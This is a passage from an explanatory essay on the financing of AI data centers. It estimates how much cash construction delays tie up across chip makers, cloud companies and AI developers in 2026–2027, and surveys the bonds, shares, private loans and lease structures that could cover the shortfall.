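Many large cloud contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. According to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus, such committed contracts produced 96% of its 2024 revenue. These contracts protect a cloud company if a customer no longer wants the capacity, but not if the company delivers it late, because payments start only when the capacity is available.

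The late-delivery terms of one big contract are public. In September 2025, Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of compute over five years from the New Jersey campus where DataOne fell behind schedule. If Nebius misses the date for a batch of capacity and can't offer a substitute, Microsoft may cancel that batch, which is milder than a right to cancel everything. A company with spare chips elsewhere could avoid the cancellation, but neoclouds rarely have many. Nebius also planned to borrow against the contract, so a canceled batch would leave it with chips, debt and a worried lender. It could probably rent the chips to another customer while compute is scarce, but it would have to find one quickly.

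Customers don't always use such rights. When CoreWeave's Texas developer ran late in 2025, CoreWeave said the customer had accepted later start and end dates, which preserved the contract's full value. CoreWeave still had to operate without that revenue during the delay. That autumn, it had about $6.9 billion of infrastructure not yet in service.

A prepayment gives the cloud company money for those months. CoreWeave's prospectus put typical prepayments at 15% to 25% of a contract's value. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% of a $9.7 billion contract with IREN, a former bitcoin miner that now rents out AI chips. That comes to about $1.9 billion, or a third of the $5.8 billion that IREN agreed to pay Dell for the equipment. Microsoft is in effect lending IREN money that IREN repays in compute. If the site is late, Microsoft has paid for compute it can't use.

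A customer can go further and supply the chips itself, an option Oracle has discussed with its investors. The cloud company then doesn't have to buy them, but the customer's chips sit idle if the building is late. CoreWeave supplies its own chips for the buildings it rents from Core Scientific. Under their 2024 agreements, it also funded much of the work on those buildings, recovering part of the money through lower monthly fees. It therefore stands to lose more from a delay than an ordinary tenant would.

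### A building three months late

Suppose a cloud company orders $3 billion of chips for a data center of about 100 megawatts. The figures are invented but roughly realistic, and the example leaves out the server builder.

The chips arrive on April 1, and payment is due on June 1. The cloud company borrows the $3 billion at 8% a year, so it owes $20 million a month in interest from then on. The building's developer has borrowed $1.2 billion at the same rate and owes $8 million a month. It should hand the building over on April 1 and then collect $12 million a month in rent. After a month of installation and testing, an AI developer starts paying the cloud company $100 million a month for the compute and earns $120 million a month from its own users.

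Instead, the building's developer hands it over on July 1, so the AI developer's payments start on August 1 instead of May 1. The table shows how much cash each company gains or spends between April 1 and July 31, in millions of dollars. The last column assumes the contract also requires the building's developer to pay the cloud company two months' rent in cash for every month of delay.

| Company | Building on time | Three months late | Change caused by the delay | Change with the penalty |
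|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | +3,000 | +3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company | −2,788 | −3,052 | −264 | −192 |
| Developer | +16 | −20 | −36 | −108 |
| AI developer | +60 | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| Total | +288 | −72 | −360 | −360 |

The chip maker loses nothing, because it delivered on time and its contract has no terms about the building. The cloud company loses $300 million in payments from the AI developer but saves $36 million in rent. The AI developer saves that $300 million but loses $360 million in revenue from its users. If it had wanted the compute for training, it would have no such revenue to lose yet, so it would keep the $300 million, but its model would be late.

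The penalty moves $72 million from the developer to the cloud company. This triples the developer's shortfall but covers only about a quarter of the cloud company's, because the rent on the building is small compared with the income from the chips inside it. A penalty large enough to cover the cloud company's whole shortfall could bankrupt a small developer. Many leases grant the penalty as free rent after handover, which doesn't help the cloud company during the delay.

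The delay costs the four companies a combined $360 million, which is what users would have paid. The penalty doesn't change this total, because payments between the companies cancel out.

### When waiting for payment reduces borrowing

If the chip maker had agreed to wait for payment until the customer accepted the compute, the cloud company would have spent only $12 million by July 31, all of it on rent, and the chip maker would still be waiting for $3 billion. Whether the industry as a whole would then need less money from outside lenders depends on what the chip maker would have done with the cash.

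A chip maker with Nvidia's margins can wait for payment unusually cheaply. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its sales after the cost of making its products, so $3 billion of chips costs it roughly $750 million, most of which it has already paid to suppliers. The other $2.25 billion covers research, taxes and a large profit. If Nvidia can do without that profit for two months, the group needs to raise perhaps $1 billion instead of $3 billion. If Nvidia borrows the full amount to keep buying back its shares, the group still needs $3 billion, though probably at a lower interest rate than the cloud company would pay.

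In the six months to July, the amount Nvidia's customers owed it grew by $24.6 billion. Nvidia also spent $45.3 billion on share buybacks and dividends and raised $24.9 billion by selling bonds. It didn't say that the bonds financed its customers, but it would have needed to borrow less if customers had paid sooner or shareholders had received less.

Nvidia paid its shareholders another $28.1 billion in the October quarter. If it suspended those payments for a year, it could, without borrowing, give customers extra time to pay more than $100 billion. That is a large sum even compared with Musk's "hundreds of billions." But its shareholders had just seen the share price fall by more than 40%, and its suppliers expect it to honor $390 billion of commitments. If orders slowed while customers paid late, Nvidia would have less cash just when its customers needed more time.

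A server builder is much less able to wait for payment. Most of what it charges for a rack goes to the chip maker and other suppliers, so if a cloud company pays three months late, the builder must borrow nearly the whole price or delay its own payments.

Customer prepayments work the same way. When Microsoft pays IREN early out of spare cash, IREN borrows less and nobody else has to borrow more. An AI developer funded by investors has to raise the money for a prepayment first, so its fundraising rises by as much as the cloud company's borrowing falls.

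## How much cash a delay ties up

When the building in that example opened three months late, $3 billion of chips sat idle, but the cloud company was only $264 million short of its plan. Whether Musk's "hundreds of billions" is plausible depends on which of these amounts he meant. If the industry has to raise the full price of its idle equipment a second time, a delay of a few months easily costs that much. If it only has to replace the income it misses, a three-month delay probably costs about $100 billion or less.

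### Counting the price of idle equipment

The simplest estimate multiplies the industry's spending by the extra wait:

*money tied up = yearly spending × added lag in years*

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts this year's worldwide investment at about $1 trillion. At that pace, a three-month delay ties up about $250 billion.

An example shows where the formula comes from. A company that buys $1 billion of equipment every week and normally switches it on 26 weeks later has, at any moment, paid for $26 billion of equipment that isn't earning yet. If the wait grows to 39 weeks, the idle equipment grows to $39 billion, and the company has to find another $13 billion. It has to do this only once, unless the wait grows again or it spends faster.

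The added lag is an average over all the spending, including spending on sites that open on time. If half the sites open six months late and the other half open on time, the added lag in the formula is three months.

Spending will probably be much higher in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to raise their capex from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Three months of that spending would be more than $375 billion. Morgan Stanley forecasts $1.641 trillion for eight companies, or about $410 billion over three months, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion on AI* (2026). The lowest of these forecasts, the analysts' consensus of about $1.1 trillion in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures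 (actual and consensus)*, gives about $275 billion.

None of these groups of companies matches the AI industry exactly. TrendForce's nine include four Chinese companies but leave out SpaceX and the neoclouds, and some of their spending goes to ordinary computing. But Goldman Sachs, which tries to count only AI, expects investment to rise from 0.9% of world output in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027. That also implies roughly $1.5 trillion in 2027, so TrendForce's total is reasonable to use.

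The lag can also grow if companies have to pay earlier. According to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), TrendForce recently raised its forecast for 2027, partly because some suppliers now want money in advance, which makes cloud companies pay sooner. TrendForce also expects AI server makers to sell nearly $920 billion of servers in 2027. Paying for all of them one month earlier would tie up about $77 billion, even if every building opened on time.

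Faster installation frees cash. In October Nvidia announced DSX POD, a data center that arrives in shipping containers, already connected and tested at a factory. Nvidia says this can cut work on site from six months to as little as 14 days, according to 中国证券报's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026). Saving five and a half months on every AI server sold in 2027 would free about $420 billion. Nothing like that will happen in 2027, because Nvidia and its partners don't plan to start deliveries until early that year, and the containers need a site that already has power, cooling and network connections, which late sites tend to lack.

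### Counting the income that fails to arrive

The formula for money tied up contains a hidden assumption, which is that a company gets back the full price of its equipment on the day it switches it on. That is roughly true of a shop, which recovers the price of its stock when it sells it. A data center takes years to earn back its cost. If it opens three months late, the owner has lost three months of income so far, which is much less than the price of the site:

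*missing cash = delayed spending × yearly cash return per dollar spent × delay in years*

A site's cash return is its yearly income minus the costs that stop when it is idle, all divided by what it cost to build. If each dollar spent on a site returns 25 cents a year, a three-month delay to $1 trillion of purchases costs $62.5 billion. That is a quarter of the $250 billion tied up, because the cost of a delay is the money tied up multiplied by the cash return. The two amounts would be equal if a data center earned back its whole cost in one year.

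Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, came close to claiming that in Berlin on October 21. He estimated that a one-gigawatt site costs about $50 billion, including land, power, buildings, equipment, storage and cooling, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026). He assumed the site would earn $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay would cost its owner $10 billion. On those figures, each dollar invested brings in 80 cents a year before running costs. Huang was introducing DSX POD in the same speech, so he had a reason to make delays sound expensive.

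His price of $40 billion a year is real but unusual. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared it with prices in company disclosures and found that it matches what customers pay under contracts of three to six months. Under contracts of five years or more, they pay about $10 billion to $20 billion a year. Customers pay extra for short contracts because compute is scarce and they can leave when it no longer is. A borrower whose lenders want years of guaranteed income will usually have signed a long contract at the lower price.

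The middle of the long-term range is $15 billion a year. Electricity for a gigawatt running constantly costs about $876 million a year, according to *1 GW AI Data Center Electricity Consumption and Cost* (Fazal, 2026), and an idle site doesn't use most of it. Subtracting that leaves about $14.1 billion a year on a $50 billion site, or 28 cents per dollar of the site's cost. The range is 18 to 38 cents. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the economist Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a gigawatt at $41 billion, which would raise the middle estimate to 34 cents.

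At 28 cents, a three-month delay to $1 trillion of spending costs $70 billion, a little more than the illustrative figure. At Huang's price, after electricity, it costs $195 billion. Both figures assume that the owner rents out its compute. A company that uses its chips to answer its own users' questions may earn more from them. A company that is training a model earns nothing from its chips at first, so a delay sets back its training but doesn't reduce its immediate income.

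### Who has to find the whole price again

For a builder that planned to use the same funds twice, the right measure of a delay is the money it ties up. The builder takes out a construction loan for its first site and replaces it with long-term debt when the site opens. The construction lender can then lend the same money for a second site. If the first site is three months late, the construction loan stays outstanding, and the builder has to find new money for the second site or postpone it. The shortfall is the whole loan, regardless of what the first site would have earned by then.

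During a delay, however, an insurer that promised long-term debt still has that money. If insurers and pension funds had already set aside $150 billion to refinance $250 billion of late sites, the financial system as a whole would be short only $100 billion. The $250 billion is therefore an upper estimate of what the industry would have to raise from new sources. This may not help an individual builder much, because an insurer that wants a finished building with a paying tenant will rarely agree to fund an unfinished one.

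Missing cash is the better measure for a company whose equipment already has long-term funding. Long leases let outside investors pay for infrastructure up front and collect their money over time, according to Epoch AI. These investors don't expect full repayment when the infrastructure opens, so a delay doesn't force anyone to raise the full price again. Faisal reported that SpaceX closed about $40 billion of debt financing in October, mostly for processors due to start work in early 2027. If the debt runs for several years and the processors start three months late, SpaceX would need to replace the income it expected from them, probably a few billion dollars, rather than raise another $40 billion.

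The large hyperscalers mostly belong in this group too, since they pay for equipment from their own income and long-term bonds. But a few months of missing income is no longer a small amount for them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion over the 12 months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. He thinks the four will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027. A three-month delay to everything they buy with that money would cost them $70 billion, more than their free cash flow in those 12 months.

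A builder that reuses construction loans from one site to the next lacks both the loan money for its next site and the first months of rent from the delayed one. Adding the two sums is correct if the rent was meant to pay for something else, but if the builder planned to repay the loan with it, adding them counts the same dollars twice.

Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the industry is moving toward project debt, joint ventures and other outside funding because the hyperscalers' spending has outgrown their income. He lists construction delays among the risks for outside investors. As more sites depend on loans that the builder must refinance when the site opens, the estimate based on the full price will apply to more of the industry.

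### Interest, wages, electricity and aging chips

A late site has many other costs, but most of them are already in the total, so adding them would count them twice. The table uses a one-gigawatt site that cost $50 billion, is three months late, and was expected to earn $15 billion a year. It assumes that the owner borrowed the full price at 8%, as in the earlier example.

| Item | Three months, in billions of dollars | How to count it |
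|---|---|---|
| Rent that doesn't arrive | 3.75 | Count in full |
| Electricity the site doesn't use | −0.22 | Subtract |
| Missing cash | 3.53 | |
| Interest on the site's debt | 1.00 | Already included, because the rent would have paid it |
| Wages | About 0.05 | Already included, for the same reason |

The wage figure is a guess that allows for 1,000 people at $200,000 a year each, which is probably generous. The electricity saving could be smaller if the owner's power contract charges a monthly minimum.

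The only new interest is on what the owner borrows to fill the gap, and it comes to less than $100 million in the first three months. Interest matters more under the other measure, where a builder that has to keep $250 billion of construction loans outstanding at 8% pays another $20 billion a year in interest.

The owner may not have to replace the full $3.53 billion right away. To avoid missing a payment, it needs only the $1.05 billion for interest and wages. It would have used the rest to repay debt, buy more equipment or build up savings, and it can put some of that off. For $1 trillion of such sites, the minimum for a three-month delay is about $21 billion. Whether companies default depends on whether they can cover this minimum, which is far below Musk's figure.

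Expensive debt raises this minimum. An undated guide from PREA, an association of real estate investors, describes neoclouds such as CoreWeave borrowing at 14% to 17%. At those rates, interest on the site would be about $2 billion every three months. At the lowest contract price in the range, rent over the same period would have been only $2.5 billion, so the owner would have had little left over even if the site had opened on time.

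Chips also age while they sit idle. Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have a useful life of six years, so a three-month delay could waste about 4% of that life. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up two-thirds of a site's cost, so the loss on a $50 billion site could be about $1.4 billion.

Adding this $1.4 billion to the missing cash would again double-count it, because the owner has already paid for the chips. The chips' aging determines whether the owner ever recovers the missing income. If newer chips make the old ones worthless on a certain date regardless of when the site opened, the owner permanently loses the first three months of rent. If the contract starts and ends three months later, as CoreWeave's did in 2025, the owner eventually collects all of the rent.

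### Payments that slip with the project

When a project is delayed, some of its payments are postponed too. The cloud company in the earlier example saved $36 million in rent because its landlord was late. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected capex for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion and attributed the cut to other companies delivering capacity late. To estimate the extra cash a company needs, one has to subtract any payments it can make later.

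The payment for chips is by far the largest one that a company can postpone. If the company learns of a delay before it has to pay for them, and its supplier lets it wait, it keeps about two-thirds of the site's cost in the bank for another three months. For the one-gigawatt site, that is roughly $33 billion, compared with $3.5 billion in missing income, so the company has more cash than it planned to have at that point. Only the money already spent on the land, building and power equipment is tied up, so the industry's total for a three-month delay, at spending of $1 trillion a year, falls from $250 billion to about $83 billion.

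虎嗅网's *黄仁勋回应AI泡沫质疑* (2026), an account of an October interview with Huang, puts announced demand for chips in 2027 at about 50 GW and the land, power and buildings available for them at only 35 to 40 GW. If companies bought all the chips, 10 to 15 GW of them would have no site to run in. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $28 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment, those chips would cost $280 billion to $420 billion. That total matches Musk's "hundreds of billions", though it starts from different figures, and the shortfall fits his August estimate of 15 GW.

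But companies rarely buy chips before they have a building, and according to the same account, a lack of sites will limit how much gets built. Some companies will take delivery of chips without a building anyway, because they have signed orders they can't cancel or fear losing their place in the queue. They seem unlikely to do this with anything close to 15 GW of chips.

### How late the industry would have to be

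The table gives the totals before subtracting any delayed payments. The missing-cash columns use 28 cents per dollar for long contracts and 78 cents for Huang's price, both after electricity costs. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Yearly spending | Average delay | Money tied up | Missing cash, long contracts | Missing cash, Huang's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (Goldman Sachs, 2026) | 1 month | 83 | 23 | 65 |
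| | 3 months | 250 | 70 | 195 |
| | 6 months | 500 | 140 | 390 |
| $1.5 trillion (TrendForce, 2027) | 1 month | 125 | 35 | 98 |
| | 3 months | 375 | 105 | 293 |
| | 6 months | 750 | 210 | 585 |

If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, an average delay of 1.6 months ties up that much money at the 2027 level of spending. Missing cash reaches $200 billion after about two months at Huang's price and after 5.7 months at the price of long contracts.

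Many sites open on time, so an average delay of several months is long. If 40% to 50% of capacity is late, as Goldman Sachs has warned, and it is four months late, like the Nebius campus in New Jersey, the average delay is 1.6 to 2 months. At $1.5 trillion a year, this ties up $200 billion to $250 billion, while the missing cash at long-contract prices is only $56 billion to $70 billion.

Musk's figure narrowly holds if builders have paid for nearly everything before a delay and must find the full price again. It also holds if most of the delayed compute would have sold at today's short-term prices. It is too high, perhaps by a factor of three or four, if long-term investors have already funded the equipment and the owners are missing only the income from it. It is also too high if companies can put off paying for chips, or if they already budgeted for some delay, since Musk was writing about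 "incremental" money.

The 2027 total is probably between the two estimates, because the industry includes both kinds of borrower. Roughly $100 billion to $200 billion seems plausible if delays are as common as Goldman Sachs expects, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of their debt falls due when a site opens. If most sites were three months late, a total above $200 billion would also be plausible.

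### Whether this is working capital

Accountants would not call most of this money working capital. If a cloud company pays $3 billion in cash for chips, its working capital falls by $3 billion that day, even if the building is on time, because equipment doesn't count as working capital. If it pays with a ten-year loan, its working capital stays about the same. Each month of delay then reduces it a little, because the company pays interest and collects no rent. Musk wrote that companies would need more working capital, but the same shortage would appear in cloud companies' accounts as a fall in working capital, not as an increase of hundreds of billions of dollars.

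The term does fit the companies that sell the equipment. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has begun selling systems built around them. In October it told investors that the cost of inventory for those sales had reduced its free cash flow, which was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter. A TPU that Google keeps for its own data centers is a long-lived asset, while an identical one it plans to sell is inventory and part of its working capital.

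Dell, which builds servers, is in a similar position. It sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in the quarter that ended in July and had unfilled orders for another $95 billion, according to EconoTimes. If its customers refused deliveries for three months, Dell could have a quarter's worth of servers in inventory.

"Bridge financing" would be more accurate for the cloud companies, since they need money to cover the period between two dates. Musk's looser wording does not affect his argument.

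### Looking for delays in company accounts

A delay at a cloud company is more likely to appear in "construction in progress," a line in the notes to its accounts that some companies call "assets not yet in service." When the company buys equipment or pays a construction firm, it adds the cost to this line. Once the asset is ready for use, the company moves the cost to another line, such as servers or buildings, and starts deducting part of it from profit each year.

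Construction in progress grows whenever a company spends more, even if nothing is late. TrendForce's forecast implies that the average cloud company's figure should rise by about 60% in 2027 even without delays. Dividing the figure by the company's monthly capex is more informative, because it shows how many months of spending are not yet in use. A company with $60 billion under construction that spends $10 billion a month has six months' worth. If this rises to eight months while monthly spending stays the same, the company has tied up another $20 billion, which matches the formula for money tied up.

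In the autumn of 2025, CoreWeave had $6.9 billion of infrastructure that it had not yet put into service. At 28 cents per dollar a year, a three-month delay to all of it would have left the company about $480 million short of cash. Much of the infrastructure was probably on schedule, so the actual shortfall would have been smaller.

The hyperscalers spend so much that even a short delay should be visible. Fitzgerald gives their capex for the quarter that ended in September, and dividing by three shows how much one extra month of waiting would add to construction in progress:

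| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Added by one more month of lag |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $26 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | About $17 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | About $12 billion |

Amazon's total includes leases and a good deal of spending outside its cloud business, so its AI equipment would account for less than $26 billion.

Construction in progress does not capture every delay, because a building that a company rents stays in the landlord's accounts until the lease begins. At the end of September, Google had $152 billion of obligations, mostly for leases that had not begun, and $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Neither is included in its construction in progress. Companies also often count certain leases as capex on the day the leases begin, so a landlord's delay can make a tenant's capex look lower. This may explain part of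 Microsoft's $5 billion cut.

The line can also be too high, because companies add equipment to it when they receive the bill, sometimes weeks before they pay. And it can drop too early, because accountants treat equipment as finished when it is ready for its intended use, but a customer may refuse to pay until a cluster has run reliably for a while. Musk described this last stage, and by then a company could already have moved the chips out of construction in progress.

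Profit is an even worse guide. A company doesn't deduct the cost of unfinished equipment from its profit, and accounting rules generally let it add the interest on construction debt to the cost of the site. A company that has already paid billions of dollars for idle chips can therefore report the same costs as one that hasn't bought them yet.

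## Where the money comes from

If delays in opening sites leave the industry $100 billion to $200 billion short in 2027, companies will have to raise that money on top of the record sums they already planned to borrow. The largest technology companies can very probably raise their share. Smaller builders have fewer options than one would expect from the industry's totals, partly because some lenders pay out only once a site is open.

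### What the 2026 totals cover

Faisal's article on Musk's post puts AI capex at nearly $1 trillion and AI-related debt at nearly $600 billion for 2026, and attributes both totals to Goldman Sachs.

The first comes from a forecast that Goldman Sachs published on August 7. The forecast covers the whole year, so companies had not yet spent all of the money when Musk posted. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, started with the $794 billion of capital spending that analysts expected from American hyperscalers. Briggs subtracted what those companies had spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI, and added AI spending by other public companies, private companies and companies abroad. The result was about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Briggs left out financial leases where possible, because another company may already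 have counted the same equipment.

The second total covers debt alone. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the precise sum and calls it a market estimate, without naming Goldman. Attributing it to Goldman is plausible, since Goldman had already counted $489 billion by late July, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). The similar figure in Goldman's August article, "just under $600 billion," measures American AI investment rather than debt.

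Subtracting the debt from capital spending does not show how much companies paid from their own cash, because borrowers often raise money well before they spend it and use some new bonds only to repay old ones.

Other counts of the debt differ a lot. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion by October, but for "advanced computing," which may be a wider category. According to EconoTimes, the Fed included bonds that companies sell only to large institutions and excluded some privately negotiated deals. Asianet Newsable's *AI debt issuance to top 500 billion by 2026* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley had counted $236 billion by the end of May and forecast $570 billion for the year. Goldman's count only seven weeks later was twice Morgan Stanley's, so the two banks are evidently not counting the same deals.

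Cailian Press cites two much lower figures for spending. The research firm IDC forecasts $521 billion for AI infrastructure in 2026, and the International Energy Agency expects capital spending by five technology companies to rise 75% from more than $400 billion in 2025, which would bring it to at least $700 billion.

| Source | What it covers | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | AI capex, all companies worldwide | About $1 trillion |
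| Analysts' consensus in August | All capex of American hyperscalers | $794 billion |
| International Energy Agency | All capex of five technology companies | More than $700 billion |
| IDC | AI infrastructure worldwide, mainly servers and storage | $521 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Debt for advanced computing, to October | More than $680 billion |
| EconoTimes | AI-related debt | $599 billion |

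These spending figures differ partly because they cover different things. If computing equipment is two-thirds of a site's cost, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, $521 billion of equipment implies about $780 billion of finished sites. Goldman also includes companies that supply the industry, such as Korean ones, so part of the remaining $220 billion in its figure is probably chip and memory factories. The five companies in the agency's figure also spend money on warehouses and ordinary computing, which Goldman tries to exclude.

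### Who has cash

Until this year, the hyperscalers paid for most of their construction from their own income. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicted that investment would outgrow that income and force companies to borrow. This has now happened at two of the richest companies in the world.

Osmonbekov reported that Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in one quarter. Its operations still brought in about $33 billion that quarter, and a 6% cut in capex would have brought free cash flow to roughly zero. A late data center would be a minor problem for a company with that much cash coming in.

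Google's parent, Alphabet, had a larger shortfall of $9.1 billion in the same quarter. But it ended 2025 with about $127 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly, according to its annual results. At $9.1 billion a quarter, that would last more than three years. Alphabet has also been raising money while investors are willing to provide it. It sold a 100-year bond in February and later announced an $85 billion fundraising, Asianet Newsable reported. Its reserves alone could have covered the low end of the industry's estimated shortfall, though it is unlikely to pay for a competitor's delayed site unless it wants the compute.

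Anthropic is in a different position because it mostly rents its compute. The Associated Press reported that in November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic's share of that depends on the banks' fees and on whether existing shareholders sold some of the shares. If Anthropic received nearly all of it, it could build about 1.6 GW of data centers at $50 billion per gigawatt, or rent 5.4 GW for a year at $15 billion per gigawatt, the middle of the range for long contracts.

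Unless Anthropic has paid in advance, its money does not help a cloud company much during a delay, because Anthropic does not pay until the compute works.

Hyperscalers report waiting three months to two years between investing and earning, according to Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), an interview with two of the bank's credit specialists. One of them, Amanda Lynam, expects the share of capex that hyperscalers finance with debt to peak in 2027 because of this lag. Goldman's borrowing forecast therefore already allows for a normal lag, and the delays Musk warns of would add to it.

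### Company bonds

A company bond is a loan that investors can trade. Rating agencies call a bond investment-grade if they think default is unlikely. The rest are called high-yield, or junk, bonds. All the hyperscalers have investment-grade ratings, so insurers and pension funds can buy their bonds in large amounts.

The hyperscalers sold $108 billion of bonds in 2025. Goldman Sachs counted $194 billion by August 2026 and expected about $250 billion for the year. But five hyperscalers had already sold $296 billion by November 8, including $67 billion in one week, according to Cailian Press's *高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

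Borrowing this way is still cheap. Investors charge a company the yield on government bonds plus a spread for the risk. Zach Ablon, the other Goldman specialist, said the spread for leading AI companies had nearly doubled over 12 months, from a low of 0.74 percentage points. With ten-year government debt at about 5%, that suggests an interest rate of roughly 6.5%. The increase adds about $700 million a year to the interest on $100 billion of bonds, which a hyperscaler can afford.

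Lynam estimated that the hyperscalers could borrow about $2 trillion more and keep their investment-grade ratings. But investors may not want that many of their bonds, because they avoid holding too much of any one company's debt. The three largest borrowers in the American investment-grade market are banks, and each makes up at most 2.3% of the main index. If each hyperscaler borrowed as much as those banks, the market would absorb about $510 billion more.

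The hyperscalers have sold about $100 billion of bonds since Goldman made that estimate, which would leave them room to borrow around $400 billion more. If they spend the consensus $1.1 trillion in 2027 and borrow 35% of it, as Lynam expects, they would need $385 billion, nearly all of that room, even if every site opened on time.

The limit is soft, though. Lynam described it as a convention, and some of the $100 billion came from investors in other countries. Companies have sold bonds in Canadian and Australian dollars, sterling and yen, and Lynam thought Europe could contribute much more. Europe seems to have started doing so, since the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) examines big technology companies' growing presence in the market for bonds in euros.

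Investors are pickier about very long bonds. Early in 2026, according to Ablon, about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in a large AI sale, but by the end of June about half as many would. Ablon pointed out that Amazon was selling books 30 years ago, and that investors find it easier to judge a company over three, five or ten years. Shorter bonds are easier to sell, but a company has to replace them sooner, possibly before the site they paid for has earned back its cost.

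### New shares

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the cash, and no lender can force it into default if a site is late. But existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the company.

A company that sells new shares has to give up more of itself to raise the same amount when its share price falls. A company worth $200 billion that sells $10 billion of new shares gives the buyers 4.8% of the enlarged company. If its value has fallen by 40%, to $120 billion, the same sale gives them 7.7%. Nvidia's shares fell by 40% between early October and Musk's post, and many AI companies' shares also fell.

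A delay can also push down the share price just when the company needs to sell shares. Companies that raise money early avoid this problem. Anthropic timed its offering well, whether by luck or skill. By December 4 its shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune, so it could probably sell more.

### Private loans

Private lenders are funds that lend directly to companies instead of buying bonds on a market. They can negotiate unusual terms and move quickly, which suits a builder with a half-finished site, but they charge higher interest rates. A neocloud can pay 14% to 17%.

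Goldman Sachs expects these private funds to provide much of the financing once the bond market can't absorb more debt. Lynam counted $4.5 trillion that private funds worldwide have raised or can call on from their investors but have not yet spent. Even $200 billion to cover delays would be less than 5% of that.

But the $4.5 trillion includes funds for buying whole companies and ordinary real estate, and their managers can't put it all into data centers. Private funds did nearly $200 billion of data center deals between early 2025 and July 2026, according to 中财网. They would have to do that much again within a year, on top of their normal lending, to cover the upper estimate of the shortfall.

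Some private lenders also have less to lend. Business development companies, funds that make loans to smaller firms, have fallen in price, and investors are taking out more money than they put in. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, says the funds continue to limit withdrawals. These funds are among the investors that hold the riskier parts of data center debt.

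Six asset managers, private-equity firms and banks are behind the August plan to raise $500 billion for Nvidia's customers. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) presents the plan as a warning, because many of those customers had struggled to get ordinary credit. That suspicion is reasonable for the weaker customers, but the plan could also help sound companies that need to borrow more than their banks can lend. It adds nothing to the cash available in 2027 until the six firms have raised the money and agreed to lend it.

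### Borrowing against a site

A developer with little cash can still borrow a lot if a creditworthy tenant has agreed to rent its building. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026, Axios) reports that about 20 banks lent around $18 billion for a campus in New Mexico, partly because Oracle had agreed to lease it.

The tenant can also set up a separate company that owns the site and carries its debt. Meta did this in October 2025 for Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the new company and Meta kept 20%. The new company sold about $27 billion of bonds, paying close to 6.6%, to finance the construction. Meta rents the campus and can leave after four years. If it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to make up some of the difference. The bonds are not Meta's debt, so its accounts look stronger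 than if it had borrowed the money itself.

Technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data center spending off their balance sheets in under two years, according to law firm Quinn Emanuel's 2026 overview, *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom*.

Long bonds like Hyperion's make delays less dangerous because the owner has no construction loan to refinance when the site opens and only has to cover the missing rent. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) found that such deals had postponed a wave of repayments that worried one of its contributors six months earlier. It also warned that chips can wear out before their leases end, a problem that longer bonds make worse.

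Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that seven technology companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, including take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of what equipment will be worth. Their ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The $3 trillion total is not comparable with that debt, because it is a maximum in which a dollar due in 15 years counts the same as one due tomorrow. Other people are willing to lend because of these commitments, which are not themselves new cash.

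Once a data center is open, its owner can sell bonds and repay them from the rent. The owner usually puts the building and its lease into a trust, which collects the rent and pays holders of the safest bonds first. Investors in the riskier bonds get a higher rate and take the first losses. Goldman Sachs expects such bonds to provide some of the funding once data centers are finished. Owners can borrow cheaply this way because the buyers take no construction risk. For the same reason, a builder can't use the bonds to pay for a construction delay.

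The table shows what each source can do for the owner of a late site.

| Source | Rough yearly cost | During a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | No interest | Available immediately, if the company has another profitable business |
| Company bonds | About 6.5% for hyperscalers | Available within days to a well-known borrower |
| New shares | No interest, but a smaller stake for existing owners | Available, probably at a lower price |
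| Private loans | As much as 17% for neoclouds | Available if the lender still trusts the project |
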